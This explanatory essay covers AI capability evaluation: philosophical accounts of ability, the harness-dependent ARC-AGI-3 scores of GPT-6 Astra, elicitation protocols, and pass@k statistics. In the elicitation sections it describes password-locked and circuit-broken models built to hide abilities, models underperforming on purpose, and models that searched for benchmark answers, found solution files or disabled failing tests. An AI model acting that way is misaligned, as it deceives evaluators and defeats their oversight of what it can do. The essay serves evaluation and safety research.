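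Harding and Sharadin deal with part of this problem by allowing narrower claims about a particular deployment. The evaluator fixes the conditions that users can't change and varies the rest. On a commercial website, for example, users can usually change the prompt but not the sampling settings or the filters. If a filter blocks all hate speech, the website can't produce any, but the model behind it still has the general ability to produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) makes a similar distinction with a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racket. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to serve at that moment.

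### When different methods give the same answers

A model could add two-digit numbers by storing the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs and looking up the right one, or by adding the digits and carrying. Both methods give the same answers, so no behavioural test in that range can show which one the model uses. Harding and Sharadin admit this limit and think it probably applies to many of the abilities that interest philosophers most, such as genuine understanding of meaning rather than sensitivity to which words tend to appear together.

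The lookup table may be good enough for practical purposes. Harding and Sharadin say much the same about a man called Kevin, whose job is to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. It seems fair to say that he can detect forgeries if he has memorised every Ming vase, but if he has memorised only the vases in the test, a new one will show that he can't. A three-digit sum would likewise show what the lookup table can't do, but an evaluator would have a reason to include one only if they had decided that three-digit sums were part of the ability.

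Anwar and colleagues describe two other definitions that lead to different conclusions. One defines a capability as a close match between the model's outputs and a target function over a stated set of inputs, so the lookup table has the capability. The other defines it as a circuit inside the model that can carry out the computation, even if the circuit is never active. A model with an adding circuit that no prompt could trigger would be able to add under this second definition but not under Harding and Sharadin's, which requires the ability to show under some conditions. The second definition also depends on researchers being able to find such circuits.

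The behavioural test doesn't suit every task, even when the method doesn't matter. In translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the evaluator may have no irrelevant change to use for the second condition. She also has to guess how much rewording is enough to rule out a memorised answer.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts this definition as a philosophical account of capability. *Position* (2025) calls for evaluations to rest on an explicit theory of capability and compares several theories used to measure human abilities. Classical test theory reports average performance, while other theories estimate which of several skills the test-taker has mastered. On a test with equal numbers of addition and subtraction problems, a model that gets only the additions right has the same average as one that gets half of each right, but a skill-by-skill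 estimate would distinguish them. *Position* asks evaluators to state what a higher score is supposed to mean, because scores based on different theories aren't directly comparable.

### Older problems with "if she tried"

Harding and Sharadin's definition descends from an old analysis of human ability. G. E. Moore proposed in 1912 that a person can do something when she would do it if she chose to. According to Kittle's *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (2023), later philosophers replaced "chose" with "tried", partly because people do some things without choosing first. In 1956, J. L. Austin distinguished several meanings of "can": having an ability, having an opportunity, and having both at once.

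Austin also raised a well-known problem for the simple version. Suppose a good golfer misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have succeeded if she had tried, yet she surely had the ability. Harding and Sharadin avoid this problem by requiring only reliable success, so a model can fail occasionally and still have the ability.

Keith Lehrer's 1968 counterexample is more troublesome. A man has a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he tried to take one, he would succeed, but he is unable to try. The simple analysis implies that he can take a sweet, but most people would say that he can't.

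Harding and Sharadin recognise the same problem in language models. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems more natural to say that the training had removed the ability. They are unsure whether a claim about what such a model would do has a definite truth value.

*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) offers a possible repair. It says that a person can swim across a river if some action is practically available to her and, if she tries to do it, she swims across. Trying to take a red sweet isn't practically available to Lehrer's man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the account doesn't explain what makes an action available without relying on the idea of ability, and Kittle argues that it fails to escape Lehrer's problem.

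This repair can use the probabilities of a language model's outputs, which have no equivalent in people. For Harding and Sharadin, an action is available to a model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. Someone still has to choose how likely that text must be for the action to count as available. A person who samples once will almost certainly not see an output with a probability of one in a million, but a person who samples ten million times should expect to see it about ten times. The probability also depends on the prompt, so an action may be available under one prompt but not another.

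The difference between refusing and being unable also depends on this question. In ordinary life, a person who refrains from an action must have been able to perform it, as Vetter observes in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*. A model's refusal doesn't show that it was able to comply, because a model can learn to decline requests it would have got wrong anyway.

Schwarz, in *An argument against conditional accounts of ability*, raises a different problem. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and a rescuer can block only one shaft against the rising water. Two rescuers, in otherwise identical situations, don't know which shaft the miners are in. One would pick A because he likes the letter, and the other would pick B. The miners are in A, so only the first would succeed if he tried. Schwarz doubts that there is any useful sense in which the first rescuer can save the miners and the second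 can't.

A badly designed benchmark could create the same illusion. If the right answer to every question is yes, a model that always answers yes gets full marks and one that always answers no gets none, although neither works out its answers. The first model would fail Harding and Sharadin's test, as long as the evaluator included changes that make the right answer no.

Most of these philosophers are writing about people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reserves the word "ability" for agents. Ordinary speech is less strict. Kittle lists claims about things without minds, for example that a particle detector will be able to detect the Higgs boson, and counts them as a problem for analyses based on trying, since such things can't try. Harding and Sharadin avoid this problem by defining trying in terms of the best explanation of an output, which doesn't require the model to be an agent.

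### Where the model ends

A claim that a model can do something is also unclear unless it specifies what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its architecture and weights. They count the tokenizer (which turns text into tokens), the sampling procedure, hidden instructions, filters and tools as background conditions. They treat a fine-tuned model as a new model because fine-tuning changes the weights.

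This boundary is partly a convention, as they acknowledge. It is useful mainly because evaluators already vary the parts it leaves out. Even the tokenizer can be changed, and changing how it split up the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test of visual patterns, significantly improved language models' scores. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating a component as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed across evaluations. When software links many model calls together in complicated ways, they think it makes more sense to call the whole system a new model.

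The best boundary for a system depends on the claim being made about it. A developer about to publish a model's weights should ask what the model can do with any software that others might add. A bank buying a finished product needs a result for the whole system, including the filters and tools it can't remove. Evaluators can avoid confusion about a tool such as a calculator by stating whether it was part of the system.

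### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Scores compare the number of actions the model uses with the number people need.

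The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It carries forward any notes the model writes but doesn't preserve its private reasoning between requests. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that reasoning and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue it. The table shows the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons.

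| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort with only its own notes, and 99.9% at high effort with OpenAI's system for managing context. Both scores measure the weights combined with other software, because the weights can't play a game unless software gives them the state of the game and carries out their moves.

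The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, but this hardly matters, because the gap at maximum effort is still about 36 points. Changing the effort moves the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the other. The better score also cost less to obtain, $18,817 compared with $26,098.

On Harding and Sharadin's definition, both scores belong to the same model under different background conditions. Preserved reasoning contains the solution to a new game only if the model has worked it out, so the 99.9% is good evidence of what the weights can do with suitable support. The lower score doesn't count against that, but customers can use it to judge what to expect from software that discards the reasoning.

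OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model repeatedly had to work out the game from scratch. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation fits ARC Prize's later results with Astra.

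It is less clear which harness gives a fairer comparison between developers. ARC Prize compares them using the Standard harness because it gives every model the same interface. Harding and Sharadin would test each model under the conditions that suit it best, since identical conditions can hold one model back more than another. For example, a harness that deletes a model's earlier reasoning probably hurts performance more if the model was trained to rely on that reasoning. But if each developer supplies its own context-management software, a difference in scores may come from that software as much as from the weights. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels the harness used for each.

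Without the label, people can easily compare the wrong scores. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model with the 99.9%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. That is still a very large improvement, but the change from 7.8% to 99.9% combines a better model with a better harness. Sol's 38.3% can't be fairly compared with Astra's 99.9% either, because it comes from the public games, while Astra's score comes from a separate set that ARC Prize calls Semi-Private.

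ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For one maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrol movements. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

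## Drawing out abilities that default testing misses

ARC Prize raised Astra's score by about 36 points without changing its weights, using software that preserved the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. Evaluators of a new model don't know in advance which changes, if any, will have such an effect, so they have to search for them. This search is called elicitation, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the model's default score and its score after the search.

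Three organisations have published advice on how to search for abilities that default testing misses. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests how well AI models can work on their own, wrote detailed guidelines, but it called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. The UK government's AI Security Institute published a checklist in July 2025, which its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises. The newest advice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), borrows part of that checklist. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

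### Keeping some tasks back

An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best score will usually overstate the model's ability, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose she tries 20 prompts on 100 tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of getting each task right whichever prompt she uses. The best of the 20 prompts will still score about 59% on average. If she runs that prompt on 100 new tasks, it should score about 50%.

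The International Network recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets before starting. The evaluator tries things out by hand on an exploratory set of two to five tasks. She compares prompts and settings on a tuning set (METR calls it the development set), which is usually 70–80% of the tasks. The remaining 20–30% form the evaluation set, which she doesn't look at until she has finished tuning. The Network calls tuning and scoring on the same data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

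She should also run the default prompt on the evaluation set, because a gap between scores on two different sets of tasks could mean that one set was easier. The evaluation set also has to be large enough, since a score of 60% on 50 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way, which could hide a modest gap. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb because someone with thousands of tasks doesn't need most of them for tuning.

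Held-out tasks protect against being misled by a lucky score, but they usually come from the same benchmark as the tuning tasks and share its quirks. A prompt that exploits those quirks will do well on both sets and may do badly in real use. METR hopes eventually to choose its task sets so that each differs from the next about as much as the test set differs from the real world.

### From the default run to fine-tuning

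The first run uses the model as an ordinary user would get it. It provides the baseline and often exposes mistakes in the test itself. METR lists bugs such as code that cuts off the instructions, incorrect automatic scoring, and a time limit that ends the run too soon. The Network advises evaluators to start with small runs and read the transcripts, especially the failures, before paying for a full run. It also advises them to record which company served the model, because providers may run the same weights with different limits on text length or less precise arithmetic.

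Next, the evaluator rewrites the instructions and adds solved examples. This helps when the model has misread the task or answered in the wrong format. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety risks, cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues (2023) in which small formatting changes shifted the scores of some open models by up to 76 percentage points. It also cites a post by Anthropic in which changing "(A)" to "(1)" or adding a space shifted accuracy by about 5 points. These results come from older models, and newer ones may be less sensitive to formatting. Rewriting prompts takes a researcher's time but little computation, and another language model can do some of the work. The held-out score matters a great deal at this step because the evaluator is choosing among dozens of prompts.

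A better prompt must not do the task for the model, as the addition prompt did by including the sum. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating single words from French. A prompt may tell the model to imitate a professional translator but may not contain a French–English dictionary.

If the model refuses, rewording the prompt may not be enough. A developer can give evaluators a helpful-only version, trained to comply with any request. Redwood Research notes that this is convenient because evaluators can use the same version to test many different abilities.

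The third change is a larger token budget, which can reveal abilities that depend on long working. The International Network finds the benefit especially large in fields such as advanced mathematics. METR suggests a budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. If an engineer charging $100 an hour would need eight hours, the budget would be at least $1,600 per run. In 2024, METR saw little point in going much higher because agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) rarely made good use of the extra computation. That may be out of date, since the Network cites newer work by the AI Security Institute in which larger budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks. Evaluators are less likely to overfit a budget than a prompt because a budget is a single number, but a budget set on short tasks may be too small for longer held-out ones.

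Tools and scaffolding let the model act and see the results. At a minimum, METR wants the model to be able to reason in writing, run commands and read their output, and keep track of a task too long to take in at once. The AI Security Institute's techniques also include having several copies of a model criticise one another's work. Good scaffolding takes skilled engineers, and they can easily fit it too closely to the tasks they tune it on. For example, extra code for one awkward website will raise the tuning score but won't help with held-out tasks that use other sites. Tools also make cheating easier. The Network warns that models have searched for benchmark answers online, found solution files left in the test environment and disabled tests that their code was failing. It recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it and searching the transcripts for signs of cheating.

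Another method is to sample several answers and select one. If a model is right 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of ten answers will be right 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). This takes ten times as much computation, and it helps only if somebody can recognise the right answer. A person breaking into a computer finds out at once whether an attempt worked, but a novice who follows bad laboratory advice may not find out for weeks, if ever. An evaluator who selects answers with the benchmark's answer key is therefore using a check that the model's users may not have, and held-out tasks don't correct for this if she uses their key as well. She could instead take the most common answer, which works well when the wrong answers are scattered but badly when the model often makes the same mistake.

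Fine-tuning comes last because it has the most requirements. The evaluator needs the weights or access to a training service, and either good example answers or a way to score the model's own answers. Fine-tuning may bring out an ability that no known prompt triggers. METR asks for at least basic training in following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal. Redwood Research also describes training the model on the particular dangerous task. A model can memorise the solutions it trains on, so the evaluator needs to train it on different tasks from those she uses for tuning and for the final score. Even a high score on held-out tasks doesn't show whether the training revealed the ability or taught it.

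### Which failures to fix

Some failures will remain after a month of work. METR sorts failures by how easily somebody could fix them, so that it can estimate what a moderate effort could achieve without making evaluators do all of that work.

| Type of failure | Example | On the tuning tasks | On the held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
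| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Look for a fix that doesn't harm other tasks | Leave it, or treat it as spurious |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it | Leave it |

A failure counts as spurious if a small fix would work on nearly every kind of task. According to METR, practical signs include that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject can spot and correct the failure, and that it keeps happening in the same direction. For example, a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a bias that light training could probably remove. If its estimates are too high on some tasks and too low on others, it is more likely to lack the ability to judge difficulty.

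METR accepts that counting failed runs as successes could inflate the score if some failures are misclassified. The choice of remedy can make a noticeable difference. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 held-out tasks, fails 50 for real reasons and refuses 10. If the evaluator counts the refusals as successes, the score is 50%. If she reruns the refused tasks instead, the model will probably solve four or five of them, since it solved 40 of the 90 it attempted, for a score of about 44%. The 50% figure is acceptable for a safety team that wants a cautious upper bound, but it would mislead a customer.

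METR's repairs to held-out runs also conflict somewhat with the Network's rule that evaluators use the evaluation set only for the final score. METR addresses this by letting a third party read the transcripts. The reviewer checks that every run marked as a failure has an explanation. If the same problem appeared in the tuning tasks and was one of the main ones, the reviewer also checks that the evaluators had tried to fix it there.

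### When to stop

Under METR's rule, evaluators keep working on the tuning tasks until they have dealt with every spurious failure. They may then stop if they have addressed all the major types of failure, or if they have addressed the five biggest and new ones keep taking their place. They finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team, trying 100 strategies, would find one within a week. METR suggests testing the declaration by asking another team to try to improve the model.

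The limit on effort is partly financial. METR designed its protocol so that a small team could finish an evaluation in about a month for less than $2 million, since a developer might need ten a year.

Some patterns in the results suggest that the evaluator stopped too early or made a mistake. Failures on easy tasks often mean that the elicitation was poor, and success on very hard tasks may be a lucky guess. If the model scores far higher on the tuning tasks than on the held-out ones, the evaluator may have overfitted, and METR recommends trying a less closely tuned version. If discarding faulty runs lowers the score significantly, which it never should, somebody may be trying to make the model look weak.

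The International Network also requires evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded, and why. Without that record, an outsider can't tell whether an evaluator who found nothing searched thoroughly or only briefly.

### Testing elicitation on a hidden ability

When elicitation finds nothing, the model may have no further ability, or the methods may be weak. To tell which, researchers need a model whose real ability they already know, and they can build one by training a model to use an ability only when the prompt contains a password. *Password-locked models*, an earlier post from Redwood Research, says that studying such a model shows how well evaluations work on a model that "isn't trying" and how well an organisation could hide what its model can do.

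Greenblatt and colleagues made the first systematic test of fine-tuning on these models, using code, competition maths, multiple-choice questions and explanations of faults in code. For code, the strong model was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter coding model, which they first trained to do better on the problems. The weak one was Pythia-1B, a much smaller model that they trained to imitate the strong one, so that it made a real attempt and usually failed. They then trained a copy of the original DeepSeek model on two kinds of example:

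- a problem x, followed by the weak model's answer to x
- the password, x and the password again, followed by the strong model's answer to x

The finished model answers like Pythia unless it is given the password. Its score with the password measures how much ability there is to find, and the researchers try to reach that score without the password.

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a whole program. On the fourth task, explaining faults in code, the model never matched the score it got with the password, no matter how many reference explanations it trained on.

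Training on demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked others too, even when Greenblatt and colleagues had locked each subject with a different password. Training on material they had never locked was much less effective.

Poor demonstrations worked less well. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama but often remained far below its real ability, however many examples they added. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for weapons-related and cyber abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions anyone can draw from those tests. The problem will get worse if models surpass human experts, because nobody will then be able to write demonstrations as good as the model's best work.

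Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad, but it doesn't need demonstrations. In one version, the locked model answered 640 problems and the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers, repeating this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining faults. It did worse on maths, where Pythia was so bad that the locked model rarely produced a right answer to reward. In 640 attempts, a model that is right once in 20 will give about 32 correct answers, while one that is right once in 100,000 will almost certainly give none, so there will be no correct answers to train on.

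### A harder lock

Fine-tuning might have worked so well because the lock was weak. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary password-locked models with tougher ones built by circuit-breaking, which trains a model's internal activations away from the patterns that normally produce a given output. Here, the disruption applied when the password was missing.

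They tested both kinds on multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, and also gave the models programming problems. The methods without training included showing the model solved examples and prefilling, or writing the first words of its answer for it to continue. They also tried activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern of numbers to the model's internal activations while it runs.

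Prompting recovered the hidden ability on the multiple-choice questions, even in the circuit-broken models, and combining techniques tended to help. Steering failed. On the programming problems, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability. Training against refusals, one form of fine-tuning that worked, needs no examples of good code, so it is the next best choice when good demonstrations are unavailable. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the necessary access.

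Relying on prompts is risky because a prompt that brings out a hidden ability on a multiple-choice test may fail on open-ended work, which is usually closer to the real danger. One possible reason is that a multiple-choice answer needs only one correct token, while a program needs many in a row, and the lock that hides the ability can interfere at every step.

The result also depends on how the researchers locked the models. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their multiple-choice models to keep giving weak answers even after a prompt containing a correct example. But they made no special effort to make the models resistant to jailbreaks, and they warn against using them to judge prompting methods.

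### Planted abilities and natural ones

Researchers plant hidden abilities in models because they know of few natural cases in which prompts fail to reveal an ability a model has. Greenblatt and colleagues mention one case, in which language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. This resembles a password lock because a cue in the prompt changes the quality of the answer.

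They also give reasons why natural cases could be harder. A locked model can follow a simple rule about whether the password is present, while natural underperformance may depend on the context in a more complicated way. The locked model's bad answers come from a weak model trained to imitate the strong one, which gives reinforcement learning some early successes that a natural case might lack. The researchers also trained the strong behaviour heavily before hiding it, so it may be easier to draw out than an ability the model learned incidentally.

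Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether a lock is unusually easy to undo when it is added by late fine-tuning. They trained tiny transformers, with 18 million parameters, to apply a sequence of simple functions to four digits. They locked some of these models from the start of training and others only afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but still only a small amount. This is somewhat reassuring, though the task and the models were far simpler than those that concern evaluators.

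Password locks also imitate only hidden abilities that the right cue switches on. A model that can do competition maths only when it writes out its reasoning lacks enough computation when it answers directly, and demonstrations of direct answers are unlikely to make up the whole difference. The success of fine-tuning on password-locked models therefore doesn't justify skipping the larger budget or the tools.

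### Training very few parameters

Another way to study a latent ability is to ask how small a change to the weights will bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) compares a pretrained model with a version in which training can change every weight. It then measures how much of the gap between the two training can recover when it can change only a few randomly chosen parameters:

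share of gap recovered = (score with few parameters − pretrained score) ÷ (fully fine-tuned score − pretrained score)

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. If the pretrained model scores 20% and the fully fine-tuned one 80%, recovering half the gap means scoring 50%. In a model with a billion parameters, 100 is one in ten million. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fits the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered, and the pattern held across several model families and sizes, including reasoning models.

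So few numbers can't store much new knowledge, which suggests that most of the recovered performance was already within reach. However, "up to half" describes the most favourable cases. The figures are upper bounds on how many parameters the task needs, because a better choice than a random one might need fewer. The gap is measured up to the fully fine-tuned score, so recovering 95% of it doesn't mean reaching 95% of what the model could do with better training or tools. Part of the gap may also be trivial, for example if a pretrained model knows the answer but doesn't give it in the format the marking program requires. Changing few parameters doesn't necessarily make the procedure easy, since the evaluator still needs access to the weights and something to train on.

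### How large the gap is in practice

Researchers sometimes express an elicitation gap as an equivalent increase in training computation. A tenfold gain means that the improved system performs like a model trained with ten times the computation and tested without the improvement. The AI Security Institute reports that elicitation can match a five- to twentyfold increase. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Davidson and colleagues in which some techniques helped as much as increasing training computation 10 to 100 times. The LATS scaffold was equivalent to about a tenfold increase.

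METR measured how much additional training and changes to prompts and tools improved agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, to learn how large a safety margin an evaluation should allow for later improvements. According to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur, OpenAI's training after pretraining raised the agents' success by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's changes to the prompts and tools brought smaller gains that weren't statistically significant.

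This could mean that a competent developer leaves little for others to find. METR thinks someone could probably do significantly better, especially with access to the weights. But METR may have picked tasks at just the level where GPT-4 agents had the most room to improve, which would exaggerate the effect of the training.

More recent results show that scaffolding can still matter a lot. Changing the harness raised Astra's score by about 80 points at low reasoning effort, more than twice the gain at maximum effort. The gap between default and improved scores therefore depends on the default as much as on the model. An evaluator can make the gap look very large by starting from a bad setup, or tiny by choosing a test on which the default score is already 95%.

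### What a failure to improve the score shows

If a developer's own team can't get much more out of a model in a month, METR regards this as moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. It cautions that the team may have missed a simple trick, and that general progress in building agents may later make a difficult improvement easy.

How much the result should reassure anyone also depends on how often the procedure would have found a hidden ability. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is hiding one. If her procedure would find it 90% of the time, a failure to find anything reduces that chance to about 4%. If the procedure would find it only half the time, the chance is still about 18%. (These numbers are invented.)

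METR suggests checking a procedure by running all of it on a password-locked model and seeing whether the final score is as high as it would have been without the lock. If it is, the procedure can defeat that lock, but it may well detect natural cases less often. A failure would be more informative, because an evaluator whose methods can't find an ability that somebody planted has little reason to trust them on a real model.

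Evidence that a model lacks an ability is weakest when the evaluator has used only prompts. The model may underperform on purpose, and an evaluator using prompts can only ask it to do its best. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations depends less on the model's cooperation. Reinforcement learning falls in between, since it can reward only the good answers that the model produces.

An evaluator who finds no improvement can still report what she tried and how well the model did. She might write that, after a month of prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning on expert demonstrations, the best version of the model completed 6 of 50 held-out tasks. With so few tasks, sampling error alone means the true success rate could be as high as about 24%. That estimate doesn't account for the chance that she overlooked a better method, which she has no way to calculate.

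## Telling latent ability from newly taught ability

Fine-tuning sometimes raises a score from almost nothing to 80%, either by bringing out an ability the model already had or by teaching it a new one. The score alone is not enough to tell which happened. A model that translates Welsh well after training on 100,000 Welsh translations, for example, could have learned the skill from them. Enough training can produce almost any skill that people can demonstrate or grade, so success after training doesn't show that the model had the skill before.

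A safety team needs to know whether a model's ability was latent or newly taught because that affects what an attacker would need. Bringing out a latent ability may take one good example or a lot of patience. But if virologists had to write 5,000 demonstrations before a model could help with a virus, an attacker would need virologists too, and those virologists could probably do the work without the model.

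The answer also affects forecasts. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model gained in pretraining, an evaluator can test the model beforehand to estimate what it will be able to do after this training. If the training adds new abilities, that test could miss them and give false reassurance.

### How little help is enough

An evaluator can judge whether an ability was latent by how few training examples, trained parameters or attempts are needed to elicit it. Each of these measures depends on its own assumption.

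Counting examples works as a test of latent ability only if the examples contain too little information to teach the skill. The password-lock experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues meet this condition, because a single demonstration often restored most of a model's hidden coding ability, and one program is not enough to teach a model to program. The condition can fail for narrower skills, since one example might teach a simple cipher and one sentence might reveal the only difficult step in a recipe.

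Training just 10 to 100 parameters can close up to half the gap to full fine-tuning. This suggests that the ability was already latent, if we assume that so few numbers can't store a skill. But a small change might connect two skills that the model had never used together, and it isn't obvious whether to call the combination latent or newly taught.

An evaluator can test for latent ability without any training by sampling the original model many times and checking whether it ever gets the answer right. She has to assume that the right answers came from ability rather than luck, and that the number of attempts is realistic. Most of the recent dispute over reasoning models depends on this test.

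None of these counts has a principled cut-off between latent and newly taught ability, though ten examples suggest the ability was latent and a million suggest it was taught.

### Calculating pass@k

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model gets a problem right with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

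The evaluator doesn't know p. She could sample exactly k answers and note whether any is right, but this gives only a yes or a no, and another batch might give the opposite result. It is better to draw a larger number of answers, n, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of k of them would include a correct answer:

1. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k answers from n.
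2. Since n − c answers are wrong, there are C(n − c, k) ways to choose k answers that are all wrong.
3. A random selection therefore contains no correct answer with probability C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).
4. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

Suppose a model gets 2 answers right out of 64. For k = 1, the estimate is 1 − 62/64, or 0.03. For k = 32, a random selection of 32 answers misses both correct ones only if both are among the 32 left out, which happens with probability 32/64 × 31/63, or about 0.25. The estimate therefore rises to 0.75, though it is based on the same 64 answers.

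This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. Substituting the observed rate of 2/64 for p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 0.64 for k = 32, but this method gives estimates that are too low on average. Even the unbiased estimate is very rough for a single problem, because two successes in 64 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 11%, and so with a pass@32 from about 0.12 to 0.97. Averaging over many problems makes the result much more stable.

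### When guessing looks like ability

On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time. Its pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 guesses is right, is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or about 0.99.

Short numerical answers cause the same problem, but only after more attempts. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) examined a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Before they trained it on such problems, the Qwen2.5 model they started from solved every one at least once in 8,192 attempts per problem. Someone guessing at random from the 30 values would expect to solve nearly 99% of them with just 128 attempts at each. With enough attempts, even UNIFORM, the program that picks every token at random, would score 100%.

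Evaluators can reduce the problem by choosing tasks whose answers are hard to guess, such as writing a program that has to pass several tests. They can also read the model's working and count only the answers that follow from valid steps, although this is slow for thousands of answers. Finally, they can require a minimum success rate.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a model as unable to solve a problem if its success rate is below about 2.3%, and as able to solve it if the rate is at least 12.5%. Problems in between count as neither. The lower threshold comes from a statistical rule of thumb that if something never happens in n attempts, its probability is probably below 3/n. They use 128 attempts. They set the upper threshold so that eight attempts produce one correct answer on average, though the chance of getting at least one is only about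 66%.

Those thresholds suit the symbolic puzzles that Wang and colleagues use, where a random answer is almost never right. But on a four-option test, guessing would score above the upper threshold. An evaluator who uses this method has to set the upper threshold well above the chance rate for her task.

Dragoi and colleagues use a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. They plot it for every τ from 0 to 1 instead of choosing a single threshold. Suppose model A solves every problem in half its attempts, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but A covers all the problems at τ = 0.2 and none at τ = 0.8, while B covers half at both.

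They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, with weight k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ on each threshold τ. All thresholds count equally when k is 1, but when k is 256, half the weight falls on thresholds below 0.3%, so the score mostly reflects whether the model ever succeeds. On five kinds of maths problem that differed from the training problems, the original model solved 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time and 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. The best of the trained versions reached 33.6% and 23.3%.

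A success-rate threshold excludes some real ability along with the guesses. If a model finds a genuine flaw in a bank's software in 1% of attempts, Cover@0.2 counts that as a failure, even though the flaw would be useful to an attacker. When valid successes are rare, checking the model's working is a better way to rule out guesses.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds nothing new

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines what reinforcement learning adds to a model's reasoning by comparing models before and after training on problems that a program can mark. The mathematics experiments started from four base models, which were pretrained only. Three were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the fourth was a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. Each base model and its trained counterpart received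 the same prompt, with no solved examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer at a temperature of 0.6.

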